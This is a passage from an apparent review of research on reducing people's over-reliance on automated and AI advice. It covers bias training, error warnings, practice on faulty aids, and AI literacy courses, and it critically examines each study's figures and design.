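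### Bias training without automated advice

The best evidence that bias training can work comes from research on human judgement in general. In 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues published two experiments in which people either played a computer game or watched a video about common biases. One experiment covered confirmation bias (favouring evidence for existing beliefs), explaining people's behaviour by their character, and failing to see one's own biases. The other covered anchoring, judging by resemblance to a stereotype, and assuming that other people think as one does.

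The games reduced people's bias scores by about a third or more straight away, and by nearly a quarter or more at least two months later. The videos reduced them by roughly a fifth at both times. Players made decisions, saw where their choices had been biased and practised again, whereas viewers only heard the explanation and saw examples. The comparison supports giving trainees practice and personal feedback, though a game also holds people's attention in other ways. Skitka's lesson on automation bias was more like the videos.

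The improvement also carried over to kinds of question the training had not covered. But people took the later tests knowing they were in a study of decision-making, and a questionnaire about biases may remind them of the lesson, while someone approving a dose at work gets no such reminder.

Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge addressed this problem in 2019. They gave 290 graduate students a single training session on confirmation bias. As part of their ordinary courses, the students also solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without knowing that it was connected to the training. Students who had already been trained when they solved the case were less likely to choose the worse option, which fitted the case's opening assumption. Their written answers suggested that they had spent less effort defending that assumption.

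The students' timetables determined whether they had the training before or after the case. This is a weaker design than random assignment, because the groups may have differed in other ways. The result is still encouraging for teaching people not to stick with a first answer, because doing so helped in the case. But it doesn't show that the students would question a first answer from a machine. In the case, they had to resist an assumption in a written text, and people may give more weight to a program that has been right for months.

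Other researchers have been less optimistic. In 2021, Johan Korteling and colleagues reviewed studies of bias training to see whether its effects last and transfer. Of the 52 studies they considered, only 12 adequately tested whether an effect lasted at least two weeks, and only one of those tested transfer to a different task and setting. Most of the 12 used training games, and the effects often lasted. Korteling and colleagues still concluded that there was too little evidence that such training substantially improves real-life decisions. That conclusion is compatible with Morewedge and Sellier's results because it reflects how few studies have tested transfer. It would take several failed tests to show that transfer doesn't happen.

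At least one attempt to teach people about biases in medicine has failed. Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues (2014) taught medical students on an emergency medicine placement about biases in diagnosis and how to counter them. One of these was the tendency to stop searching after finding one abnormality, so that a doctor who spots a broken bone misses another in the same X-ray. Need for closure would produce a very similar error. When students later diagnosed test cases, those who had taken the course made about as many of these errors as those who had not.

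The students may have lacked knowledge more than vigilance. Someone who can't recognise a faint second fracture won't find it by looking again. Students given the case about the Challenger decision needed no specialist knowledge to see that evidence was missing, so changing how they approached the problem could be enough. Skitka's students, who had reliable gauges, didn't need specialist knowledge either. Bias training is likely to help most when people are already able to catch the error if they look for it.

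None of these three training experiments involved automated advice. They mostly measured whether people avoided a known mistake, not whether they became worse at accepting good advice. Someone trained to look for evidence against a conclusion will also look for it when the conclusion is right, and will sometimes find something that seems convincing.

### The bias blind spot

People tend to notice biases in others but not in themselves. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this the bias blind spot in 2002, after finding that people rated themselves less prone to various biases than the average American. Most people can't be less biased than average in every respect, so many must have been mistaken.

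The usual explanation is that people judge others by what they do but judge themselves by what they remember thinking. A radiologist who sees a colleague change his category to match the software's may conclude that the software influenced him. When she changes her own category, she remembers looking at the image again and noticing something suspicious. That memory may be accurate, but she can't tell from it whether she would have noticed anything without the software's suggestion.

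This is a problem for any course that relies on explanation. A trainee can understand the lecture and agree that automation bias is common, but decide that only her colleagues need the course. She then has no reason to practise countering the bias.

A trainer can address this by collecting predictions before the practice task. Suppose ten of the suggestions will be wrong. Each trainee writes down how many of these she expects to accept, and how many she expects a typical colleague to accept. If she predicts two for herself and five for the colleague, and then accepts five, she learns how common the error is and that she makes it as often as anybody else. The trainer should collect the predictions well before the task, so that they don't prompt trainees to look for errors.

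Despite the blind spot, people sometimes overestimate a machine's influence. In the face-judgement experiment by Pearson and colleagues, people who said they had always used the guidance overstated its influence.

### Students' awareness of their reliance on ChatGPT

Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, compared how much students relied on ChatGPT with how much they thought they did. The experiment used 342 undergraduates at a Chinese university, split at random into three equal groups. Each student answered 24 multiple-choice questions on logic and probability, tables and graphs, and the credibility of claims. They recorded an answer to each question and how confident they were in it. One group then gave its final answers without help. Students in the other two groups discussed each question with ChatGPT first, and one of these groups also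 had to answer three questions before settling on a final answer:

- What is my own reason for the answer before relying on AI?
- Which part of the AI explanation is supported by evidence rather than fluency?
- What would make me reject the ChatGPT recommendation?

These questions resemble the techniques taught in a bias lesson. Having to give their own reason makes it harder for students to accept an answer without thinking, and having to say what would count against the answer makes it harder to settle on it too soon. But this was not bias training, because the students had no lesson on mental shortcuts and the questions appeared every time. The experiment can't show whether the students would have asked themselves the same questions a week later without a prompt.

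ChatGPT's final recommendation was wrong on about a third of the questions in both groups. Students who only discussed the question with ChatGPT accepted 62.4% of the wrong recommendations, while students who also answered the three prompts accepted 39.7%. Students spent an average of 105 seconds on each question with the prompts and 86 seconds without them. The extra time alone might explain some of the difference, and a group given a neutral task of the same length would have shown how much.

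To measure reliance, Ren calculated how often each student's final answer matched ChatGPT's. To measure awareness, students rated after each question how far they agreed with statements such as "The AI advice influenced my final answer." Ren converted both measures to standard scores, which show how far a student is above or below the average student. The awareness score depends on the gap between the two:

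gap = |standard score for reported reliance − standard score for actual reliance|

The awareness score runs from 0 to 1, and is higher when the gap between students' reports and their behaviour is smaller. Students who only used ChatGPT averaged 0.41, and those who also had the prompts averaged 0.59. The prompts therefore seem to have narrowed the gap.

This measure can't show whether students in general underestimate their reliance. If every student had rated ChatGPT's influence one point lower on the seven-point scale, the average would also have fallen by one point, so their standard scores and awareness scores would have stayed the same. The study shows how well students' reports distinguish those who relied on ChatGPT more from those who relied on it less. It is indirect evidence about the bias blind spot, since a whole group could share a blind spot and still get perfect awareness scores.

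After learning whether each answer was correct, students in the study rated how much the result was due to their own ability and effort, and how much to ChatGPT's advice and the difficulty of the task. Students scored high if they took credit for correct answers and blamed ChatGPT or the task for wrong ones. The average score was 0.42 without the prompts and 0.21 with them. Both figures are small for ratings on a seven-point scale, but the tendency matters for training because a trainee who blames the machine for a shared mistake may conclude that the machine is bad and not recognize that she failed to check it.

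ChatGPT also made students more confident. Their final confidence averaged 76 out of 100 when they used it freely, 72 with the prompts and 68 when they worked alone.

Ren concludes that the prompts helped students tell good advice from bad without making them reject AI in general, but the reported figures are inconsistent and can't support that conclusion. Students who used ChatGPT freely ended on its answer for 59% of the questions. They accepted a wrong answer on about 21% of all questions (62.4% of the 33.7% that ChatGPT got wrong), so they must have accepted a right one on about 38%. Even if they were correct every time they rejected a wrong answer, they could have answered at most 51% of the questions correctly, but the study reports 72.4%. The same calculation gives a maximum of 54% for the group with the prompts, and the study reports 75.1%.

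At least one of the figures must be wrong, and how much right advice the prompts led students to reject depends on which. If the 59% and the other group's reported 47% are correct, the prompts raised the share of right advice that students rejected from about 43% to 49%. By the break-even formula, they would increase the number of errors with any AI that is right more than about 77% of the time. If the accuracy figures are correct, students rejected at most 10% of right advice without the prompts and at most 18% with them, and the increase could be anywhere from nothing to a good deal.

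The accuracy figures seem more believable, because the alternative would mean that students using ChatGPT freely followed its wrong answers more often than its right ones. The finding that students accepted less wrong advice doesn't depend on which figures are right, but it comes from the same data, so it needs a replication before a trainer relies on it.

### Can training prevent automation bias?

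Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic in their influential 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that it occurs in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams. Someone who reads only this conclusion might decide that there is no point in running a course.

Much of the evidence available to them, which included Skitka's experiment and the companion study with pilots, supports their conclusion. Students did not clearly make fewer errors when they were told that they must check, when a display reminded them to check, or when they had a colleague beside them. Professional crews still made errors after being trained to verify.

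But students who had the lesson on automation bias made a third fewer commission errors than those given the usual instructions. They still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, so Parasuraman and Manzey were right if "prevented" means eliminated. If they meant that training makes no difference, their conclusion goes further than this experiment allows. A hospital would probably think the course worthwhile if it cut the number of wrong doses staff accept by a third and they did not start rejecting correct ones.

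Later research tends to support the 2010 conclusion but does not settle it. Morewedge's games reduced several biases for months but did not remove them, and Ren's students still accepted about two in five wrong recommendations even with the prompts. Neither study tested the conclusion directly, since the games involved no automated advice and the prompts were part of the task. A course on biases had no measurable effect on Sherbino's medical students. But "training" is a broad term, and a conclusion about lessons and instructions may not apply to practice with a machine that makes mistakes.

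If Parasuraman and Manzey's attention account is right, a lesson is most likely to fail when people have several tasks to do at once, because it gives them knowledge but no extra attention. It should therefore help a pharmacist who handles one prescription at a time more than a pilot who has to fly, talk on the radio and watch a dozen gauges. Skitka's students had to steer throughout the experiment, so it may have been a hard test of the lesson. Repeating it with half of the students not having to steer would show whether the lesson then helps them catch the events that the aid missed.

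## Warning people of errors and letting them practise on faulty advice

Trainers can also teach people about the machine's errors instead of about their own biases. They can tell trainees that the machine makes mistakes, tell them where it makes them, or have them work with wrong advice and then show them which advice was wrong. These methods are easy to confuse, but they should change a trainee's behaviour differently.

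People who know only that a machine makes mistakes have equal reason to doubt every piece of advice, but if they know where it makes them, they can concentrate on those cases. For example, an accounts clerk who knows that the errors occur with handwritten invoices can check those and skip the printed ones.

A trainee who practises on wrong advice and gets feedback also learns what an error looks like on the screen and whether she would have accepted it. She may work out where errors are most common if the practice cases include enough errors.

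### Why experience may outweigh a statement

A warning should raise a person's estimate of the chance of an error, but a run of apparently good advice can lower it again. Suppose a pharmacist hears that 20% of a program's suggestions are wrong, and gives the warning as much weight as ten suggestions she has seen herself, two of them wrong. She then accepts 40 suggestions without noticing a mistake. Her estimate falls to 2 in 50, or 4%.

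If she had also practised on 20 suggestions and learned that four were wrong, her estimate when she started work would have been 6 errors in 30 cases, still 20%. After the same 40 suggestions, it would be 6 in 70, or about 9%. In this simple model, practice makes her suspicion last longer without raising it at the start.

Feedback is essential because a mistake that nobody points out looks like good advice. A lack of feedback may explain why early errors made no clear difference in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues.

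### Errors that outlast the advice

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) devised a task in which wrong advice is fairly easy to spot. Participants looked at pictures of invented tissue samples and decided whether each patient had an invented disease, based on whether the sample had more dark cells or more light ones. After practising this rule, some participants classified 60 samples with labels from a supposed AI. The labels were right for 50 samples and wrong for all ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

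In an experiment with 199 people, those who saw the AI's labels misclassified 35% of these ten samples, compared with 6% for those working alone. Vicente and Matute then removed the labels, and everyone classified 25 more samples. People who had worked with the AI still misclassified 18% of the samples of the misleading type, compared with 5% for the others.

People who had worked with the AI also carried its mistake over to new cases. Five of the 25 samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no right answer. People who had worked with the AI classified an average of 2.9 of these in the direction of its mistake, compared with 2.2 for people who had always worked alone.

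Wrong advice can therefore affect decisions made after the advice has stopped, but the experiment doesn't show for how long, because people classified the last samples in the same short session. Vicente and Matute also suggest that some participants may just have needed time to get used to working without help. A case study by Kwong and colleagues (2024) hints that the effect occurs at work too. In it, a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions.

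Practising the task without the AI did not protect people from its errors. In another experiment, 99 people first classified 40 samples without help and got 7% of the misleading type wrong. When they then worked with the AI, they got 37% wrong, the same as people who had used it from the start. They could apply the rule, but their practice had not included any wrong advice. Trainers therefore can't assume that competence at the task is enough to reduce over-reliance.

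### Three tests of a warning

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested whether a short message could prevent these errors. Participants read it once, after practising the rule and before seeing any of the AI's labels.

The first experiment used 175 university students. One group read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The researchers had rounded the true error rate of about 17% to 20%.

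The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a more general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased and make wrong recommendations. Both warned and unwarned participants also read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error. The third experiment added a group that read the warning but worked without the AI throughout.

| Experiment | Group | Errors on the misleading samples, with the AI on | Errors on the same type of sample, with the AI off |
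|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Told 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | Told 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Told nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that it is better to state how often an AI is wrong than how often it is right. The averages fit that conclusion, but the difference between those two groups was not significant. The only significant difference was between students told that 20% of the labels were wrong and students told nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the misleading samples. By then, students told nothing were following the AI more than before, while the others were about as careful as at the start. The groups did not differ significantly once the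 AI was off.

Earlier research on how to word the error rate is also mixed. According to Vicente and Matute, Lacson and colleagues (2005) found that people used a diagnostic aid differently depending on whether they read that it was 80% correct or 20% incorrect. Kim and Song (2020, 2023) found that people accepted less advice when they knew its error rate, but that the wording made no difference.

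Afterwards, the students estimated how often the AI had been wrong. Those who had read nothing about accuracy came closest to the truth, averaging 22%. Students told that 20% of the labels were wrong averaged 27%, and those told that 80% were correct averaged 35%. The group with the most accurate estimates had also followed wrong advice most often. People can know roughly how often a machine fails and still not apply that knowledge to the case on the screen. The warning may have worked by making students look at each sample more carefully rather than by correcting their idea of the error rate. However, their estimates may have been different while they were deciding.

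In the second experiment, the general warning significantly reduced errors when the AI was on, from 30% to 17%. In the third, which repeated the warning and task, the difference was only three percentage points and not significant. People followed the AI more as the task went on, even if they had read the warning.

Vicente and Matute nevertheless conclude that the warning in the third experiment protected people's later decisions. Their reason is that warned participants did not differ significantly from people who had never had the AI, while unwarned participants did. But the warned group's error rate was 15%, halfway between the 6% of people who had never had the AI and the 24% of unwarned participants, and it did not differ significantly from either, so this is weak evidence that the warning worked.

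The second and third experiments are more convincing together. When their reported averages are combined, with more weight given to the more precise experiment, the warning reduced errors by about 9 percentage points while the AI was on (95% confidence interval 1 to 16) and by about 12 points after it was turned off (5 to 18). An effect of that size may justify a warning that takes a few seconds to read, but most of the over-reliance remains.

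The task also suited warnings unusually well, because anyone who ignored the AI and applied the rule would have been right almost every time. On the samples that the AI labelled correctly, people made about as many mistakes with the warning as without it, but that is weak evidence about workplaces where the AI has information that its users don't. Vicente and Matute acknowledge that warnings could make people distrust good advice, and cite Gaba and colleagues (2024), who found that people were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with an explicit warning about bias.

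In one study, warnings did not stop people from following an AI's wrong recommendations, according to Vicente and Matute. Vered and colleagues (2023) had told participants about the AI's limitations and possible sources of error, and that they could overrule it.

### A warning that sent people to the wrong page

In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues asked 93 people, most of them psychology students, to act as recruiters. For each of two jobs, a dashboard assessed ten applicants and participants chose five. In each set of ten, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it failed to recognise. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the pages about an applicant's professional background.

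All participants read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read how the AI produced its assessments, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. Another group read that data-protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards. Within each group, some people saw a single percentage for each applicant's suitability, and others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

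People who had read about errors did more of some kinds of checking. For the first job, they opened an average of 15 pages of detail about applicants' backgrounds, compared with 8 in the group given only the basic description. For the second job, they spent 32 seconds reading the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds. But those conversations did not reveal the dashboard's errors, so the extra reading could not have helped them find any. Kupfer and colleagues compared the groups on 18 measures of checking and found a significant benefit from the warning on four, so chance may explain some of the difference.

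The warning did not improve people's choices. Those who had read it picked an average of 4.39 of the five best applicants for each job, while those with the basic description picked 4.10 for the first job and 4.46 for the second. Neither difference was significant. The task was easy enough that a warning could not have improved the scores much, but the result doesn't support the researchers' advice to improve decisions by telling people about errors.

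The warned participants did think they had chosen better, rating their decisions 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for people given the basic description. Two of the four statements they rated were about how much they had checked, so the higher score may partly reflect effort. An employer who judged the warning by these ratings would have concluded that it worked.

Reading about their responsibility did not significantly change how much people checked or which applicants they chose. Researchers who imposed accountability on pilots in 1998 found a similar result. People who saw a single percentage spent less time on the overview page, perhaps because it had less to read, but they chose equally good applicants.

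A warning that a system makes errors may therefore lead people to check more without showing them where to look. In this experiment, telling people that the dashboard sometimes missed essential requirements might have helped more. The comparison also can't separate the effect of learning that errors occur from the effect of being told to check. Skitka's lesson on automation bias has the same problem.

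### Practice on missed alarms

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared a warning alone with a warning plus practice. Their participants were 24 engineering students, one of whom they excluded for not following the procedure. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, which controlled conditions such as oxygen, pressure and temperature. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair.

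The students could check the aid by looking at tank levels, gas flows and a graph of recent readings. Each check took some effort because they had to click to see a reading, which disappeared after ten seconds. They also had to write down one reading every minute and respond quickly to a symbol that appeared at unpredictable times.

All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid then handled all ten training faults correctly, while for the others it raised no alarm for two of the ten. The students recorded every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute block the experimenter told them how well they had done.

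In the 100-minute test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to respond before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had practised on missed alarms. The students who had practised had also been checking the readings more often when no alarm was showing, at 19 clicks a minute compared with 14.

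The aid missed another fault soon afterwards. This time, only 22% of the students who had started with just a warning failed to respond, compared with 18% of the others. They seem to have learned about as much from one missed alarm during the test as the others had from two in training. This is good evidence that experiencing a failure makes the difference. At work, though, the failure people learn from may itself do damage.

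The kind of practice people get also matters. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that complacency "cannot be overcome with simple practice". The students whose aid never failed in training had plenty of practice with it, but most missed the first fault that triggered no alarm.

### Whether the lesson carries over to other failures

For the last fault in the test, the aid raised an alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis. About 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with little difference between the groups. By then, all the students had experienced missed alarms, either in training or in the test, so this result does not cleanly compare practice with a warning. Still, that experience did not stop most of them from accepting a wrong diagnosis.

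The first nine faults are a better comparison because the aid had not yet failed in the test. Students in both groups looked at about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. Practice on missed alarms made students watch the system more closely when the aid gave no alarm, but did not make them check its diagnoses more thoroughly.

Bahner and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper that found the reverse pattern. Some trainees met false diagnoses during training, while others were only told that the aid might fail. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look at the system more often when the aid reported no fault. Bahner and colleagues do not mention fewer commission errors in this group, so the extra checking may not have prevented them.

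More thorough checking probably helps. In the 2008 experiment, students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings for the earlier faults, while those who accepted it had looked at 49%. This is only a correlation, and the careful students may also have understood the system better. About a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to disprove it. They needed help interpreting the readings, which practice at opening them would not provide.

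Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the machine performs. They had only about a dozen students in each group, so they could have missed a moderate benefit that did carry over, but trainers should not count on one. A hospital whose software flags dangerous prescriptions and suggests doses would need some practice cases in which the software fails to flag a dangerous prescription and others in which it suggests a wrong dose.

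Lessons that stay specific have an advantage. If one missed alarm had made the students distrust everything about the aid, they might have wasted time checking correct diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues regard this ability to tell the aid's functions apart as desirable. However, they did not report how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so it is unclear whether the practice made them do so more often.

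How readily people follow an AI's wrong advice may also depend on whether the AI raises a false alarm or misses a case. In the first of their 2026 experiments, Vicente and Matute noticed that students followed wrong labels more often when the AI called a healthy sample diseased than when it called a diseased sample healthy. The students may have thought that missing a disease was worse. But the researchers found no significant difference when they tested for one in the next two experiments. The participants were again not doctors, and their mistakes had no consequences for anyone.

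### How many errors to include, and when

Trainees who practise on a tool that rarely fails may never see it make a mistake. If the tool is wrong 2% of the time, about 67% of trainees (0.98²⁰) would see no errors in 20 ordinary cases, and they might trust it more than before. The trainer therefore has to add errors on purpose, so trainees will see more of them in the course than at work.

Practising on faulty advice can make trainees too suspicious. If five of 20 practice suggestions are wrong, a trainee may go back to work expecting a quarter of the real tool's advice to be wrong. If she then rejects a little more of its good advice, she could easily make more errors overall than she did before the course, as the break-even calculation shows.

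The spacecraft experiment can't show how serious this problem is. The aid failed on two of ten faults in training and three of 14 in the test, so the failure rate was about the same in both. The students also took the test in the same session as the training. After six months with a machine that almost never fails, they might have gone back to assuming that all was well whenever it gave no warning.

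The timing of the errors also matters. Vicente and Matute cite work by Nourani and colleagues (2021) and by Vered and colleagues, in which people who saw an AI fail early on became less inclined to follow its advice. This might protect them from its later mistakes, but seeing errors can also make people too distrustful. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided using it even when that was the wrong choice.

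Vicente and Matute kept the AI's errors out of the first ten samples in their experiments so that a bad first impression would not interfere with the effect of the warning. But a good first impression also has risks. It may have led the radiologists studied by Dratsch and colleagues to trust the AI too much, since it made no errors on their practice images.

A trainer might start with a few cases in which the tool is right and the trainee would have been wrong, so that the trainee learns what the tool is good for. The trainee could then work through a set in which the tool makes many errors of different kinds, with feedback after each case, to learn what errors look like. The last set would contain about as many errors as she will meet at work, and the trainer would tell her so, so that she learns how common errors are. This order is a reasonable guess, and a trainer who uses it should measure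 how often people reject good advice before and after the training.

To stop people forgetting, an employer could follow the course with occasional reliance drills.

### When the model changes

People who practise on faulty advice learn the errors of one version of a machine. A cockpit warning system may stay the same for years, but suppliers often replace an AI model within months, and the new model may make different errors.

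Suppose invoice-reading software makes 50 errors per 1,000 invoices, 40 of them on handwritten ones. A clerk learns this through practice, checks only the handwritten invoices and catches all 40 errors, so ten get through. The supplier then installs a better model that makes 20 errors per 1,000 invoices, four of them on handwritten ones. If the clerk still checks only the handwritten invoices, she catches four errors and 16 get through. More wrong payments go out with the better model because her training is out of date.

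A model can also start making different errors when the cases change, even if the model stays the same. A program that learned from X-rays of adults may do badly on children's X-rays when a hospital opens a children's ward, and the staff will not have practised on those mistakes.

The two spacecraft experiments suggest that people may not adapt to this without help, since what they learned from one kind of failure did little to help them with another. If what Vicente and Matute found over a few minutes also happens over months, a doctor could also keep making a retired model's mistakes and reject the new model's correct advice.

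An employer can keep a set of past cases with known answers and run each new version of the system on them before staff start using it. Comparing the new version's mistakes with the old one's would show which parts of the training are out of date. Staff could then practise on a dozen or so cases that the new version gets wrong, mixed with some that only the old version got wrong, so they also learn where they can stop checking. The employer needs to add cases regularly, because a new version may fail on something that nobody thought to include.

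## Teaching how AI works and where it fails

AI literacy training may go out of date more slowly than practice on one model's errors, because much of what it teaches applies to AI systems in general. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) cites a review that divides AI literacy into four parts: understanding AI, using it, evaluating its output critically, and ethics. Courses on chatbots often include prompt writing, which means wording a request to get a useful answer.

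The training ranges from a four-minute read to a 20-hour course. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes something in between for second-year medical students: a lecture on what AI can and can't do, followed by an exercise with a chatbot.

An AI literacy course and bias training, which covers mental shortcuts, would teach a doctor different things about the same mistake. Suppose a chatbot recommends a drug and cites a study that doesn't exist. In the AI literacy course, she would learn that the language model behind the chatbot writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, so it can produce a convincing reference to a study that nobody carried out. In bias training, she would learn that she is likely to accept the reference because looking it up takes effort and the recommendation has already answered her question. Even if she knows to check the reference,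 she may not do it at the end of a long shift.

Users who know how a language model works still can't tell from that knowledge which of its answers are wrong, because the model produces both correct and incorrect answers by predicting words.

People who know more about AI seem to follow it less. Puppart and Aru cite research by Jacobs and colleagues (2021) on clinicians choosing treatments. Those who said they were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as those who said they were "extremely familiar". This is weak evidence that a course would help, because choosing the recommended treatment is a mistake only if the recommendation is wrong, and clinicians who know about machine learning may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

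### Trained physicians with and without a language model

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran two randomised trials with physicians in Pakistan who had all taken AI training. The first, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025), began with 60 licensed physicians, 58 of whom finished. According to LUMS, Qazi's university in Lahore, their training took 20 hours and covered how to use AI tools and recognise when the AI is wrong.

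After the training, the researchers randomly gave some of the physicians access to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The others couldn't use a language model but could use anything else, such as a database of medical papers or Google without its AI summaries, according to Veeva's *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among medical doctors*, a copy of the trial's registration. Everyone had 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases. Experts then graded the answers on the possible diagnoses listed, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

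Physicians with the language model averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case, with no clear difference in speed.

The trial shows that the language model helped physicians who had taken the course, but not whether the course contributed, because everyone had taken it. LUMS nevertheless concludes that access to AI tools alone is not enough and that training is essential. To test that, the researchers would have needed to give the same language model to untrained physicians.

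*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to a language model raised physicians' scores by only 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). This trial is a poor substitute for the missing comparison, because the 20-hour course may not explain the difference between the two results. The trials used different physicians, and those without a language model in Goh's trial typically scored 74%, so they had much less room to improve than the physicians in Pakistan.

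The language model also scored 11.5 percentage points higher by itself than the physicians who were using it (95% confidence interval 5.5 to 17.5). The physicians may have rejected some of its good advice, which a course on AI's failures could encourage. Or they may have agreed with the model but written down less of its reasoning, and so earned fewer points. The physicians did better than the model in 31% of cases. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the AI seemed to miss.

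### Trained physicians and planted errors

The second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), tested what happens when the advice is wrong. Participants needed at least 10 hours of instruction with hands-on practice to enter, according to FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*. The 44 who took part had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

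The physicians again had 75 minutes for six cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual resources. Half of them received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, Qazi and colleagues had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, including most in each group, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

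| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

In the registration copied by MedPath, the first-choice diagnosis scores 18, 9 or 0 points. A partly correct diagnosis earns half marks, so the lower row does not give the share of correct diagnoses.

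These averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three where both groups had sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered the reasoning score in those cases by about 28 points. The drop was probably larger among physicians who consulted ChatGPT, because the others never saw the errors.

Twenty hours of AI literacy training therefore did not fully protect these physicians from wrong advice. It may still have helped. If physicians without it would have lost 28 points overall, the training halved the loss, and if they would have lost 14, it made no difference. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell which is true. A new trial could test this with four groups, by giving both trained and untrained physicians either sound or faulty advice.

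The study also had no group without AI advice, so part of the fall may come from cases that the physicians could not have diagnosed without sound advice, rather than from automation bias.

Training may work better when combined with other measures. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of one such measure with 72 physicians trained in AI.

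### A four-minute text for school students

Puppart and Aru did include people without the training. They randomly assigned Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts, and analysed results from 36 students. One group read only a general introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. The other group's text also explained that ChatGPT is a statistical model that predicts text, described its main limitations and risks, and gave advice on using it sensibly, with screenshots of real mistakes. This second group spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading, compared with 0.9 minutes for the group that read only the introduction.

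The students then solved eight puzzles from a mathematics competition for younger pupils. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. Students decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer, and if they declined, they chose from four other answers.

| | Longer text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
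| Right suggestions rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |

Across both groups, students accepted 52% of the wrong suggestions. The groups did not differ significantly in how many wrong suggestions they accepted, but the rise in right suggestions rejected was significant (p = 0.025).

The paper's title overstates these results. With 19 students in one group and 17 in the other, the reported averages and standard deviations are compatible with anything from a 27-percentage-point fall in the share of wrong suggestions accepted to a 13-point rise. The reported p-value of 0.236 also appears to be one-sided, and the usual two-sided value would be about 0.47. The experiment was too small to show whether the text reduced over-reliance or made it worse.

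If we take the averages at face value, the text did more harm than good. It would increase errors with any AI that is right more than 29% of the time, according to the break-even formula. Students who read it were also worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones (discriminability, d′, was 0.37, compared with 0.73 for the other group). These figures are as uncertain as the averages behind them, but they give no sign that the text improved judgement.

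Puppart and Aru doubt that the text made students suspicious of everything ChatGPT suggested, because a general aversion should have reduced over-reliance too. But the experiment can't rule out general suspicion, because students who read the longer text did accept fewer wrong suggestions, and the true decrease could have been as large as the increase in correct suggestions they rejected.

The procedure may also have exaggerated under-reliance. Students who declined ChatGPT's answer could not choose it afterwards. A student who declined a right answer to work out the puzzle herself therefore could not give the right answer, even if she found it. The longer text included tips for using ChatGPT, and if these encouraged students to think for themselves, that would have counted as rejecting good advice.

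Suspicion only helped these students a little because many of them could not solve the puzzles. They rejected wrong suggestions 69 times but chose the right answer in only 22 of those cases, or 32%. Guessing among the four remaining options would have been right 25% of the time.

Some of ChatGPT's mistakes were visible in its working. In a puzzle about four people whose ages were 3, 8, 12 and 14, its solution used an age of 6, and 21 of the 36 students accepted the answer. In another, it calculated that an object weighed −200 grams, and 19 students accepted its conclusion. A teacher could have students put each answer back into the puzzle to see whether it fits, instead of telling them that language models make reasoning errors. This would give students a reason to reject those two answers and keep the right ones.

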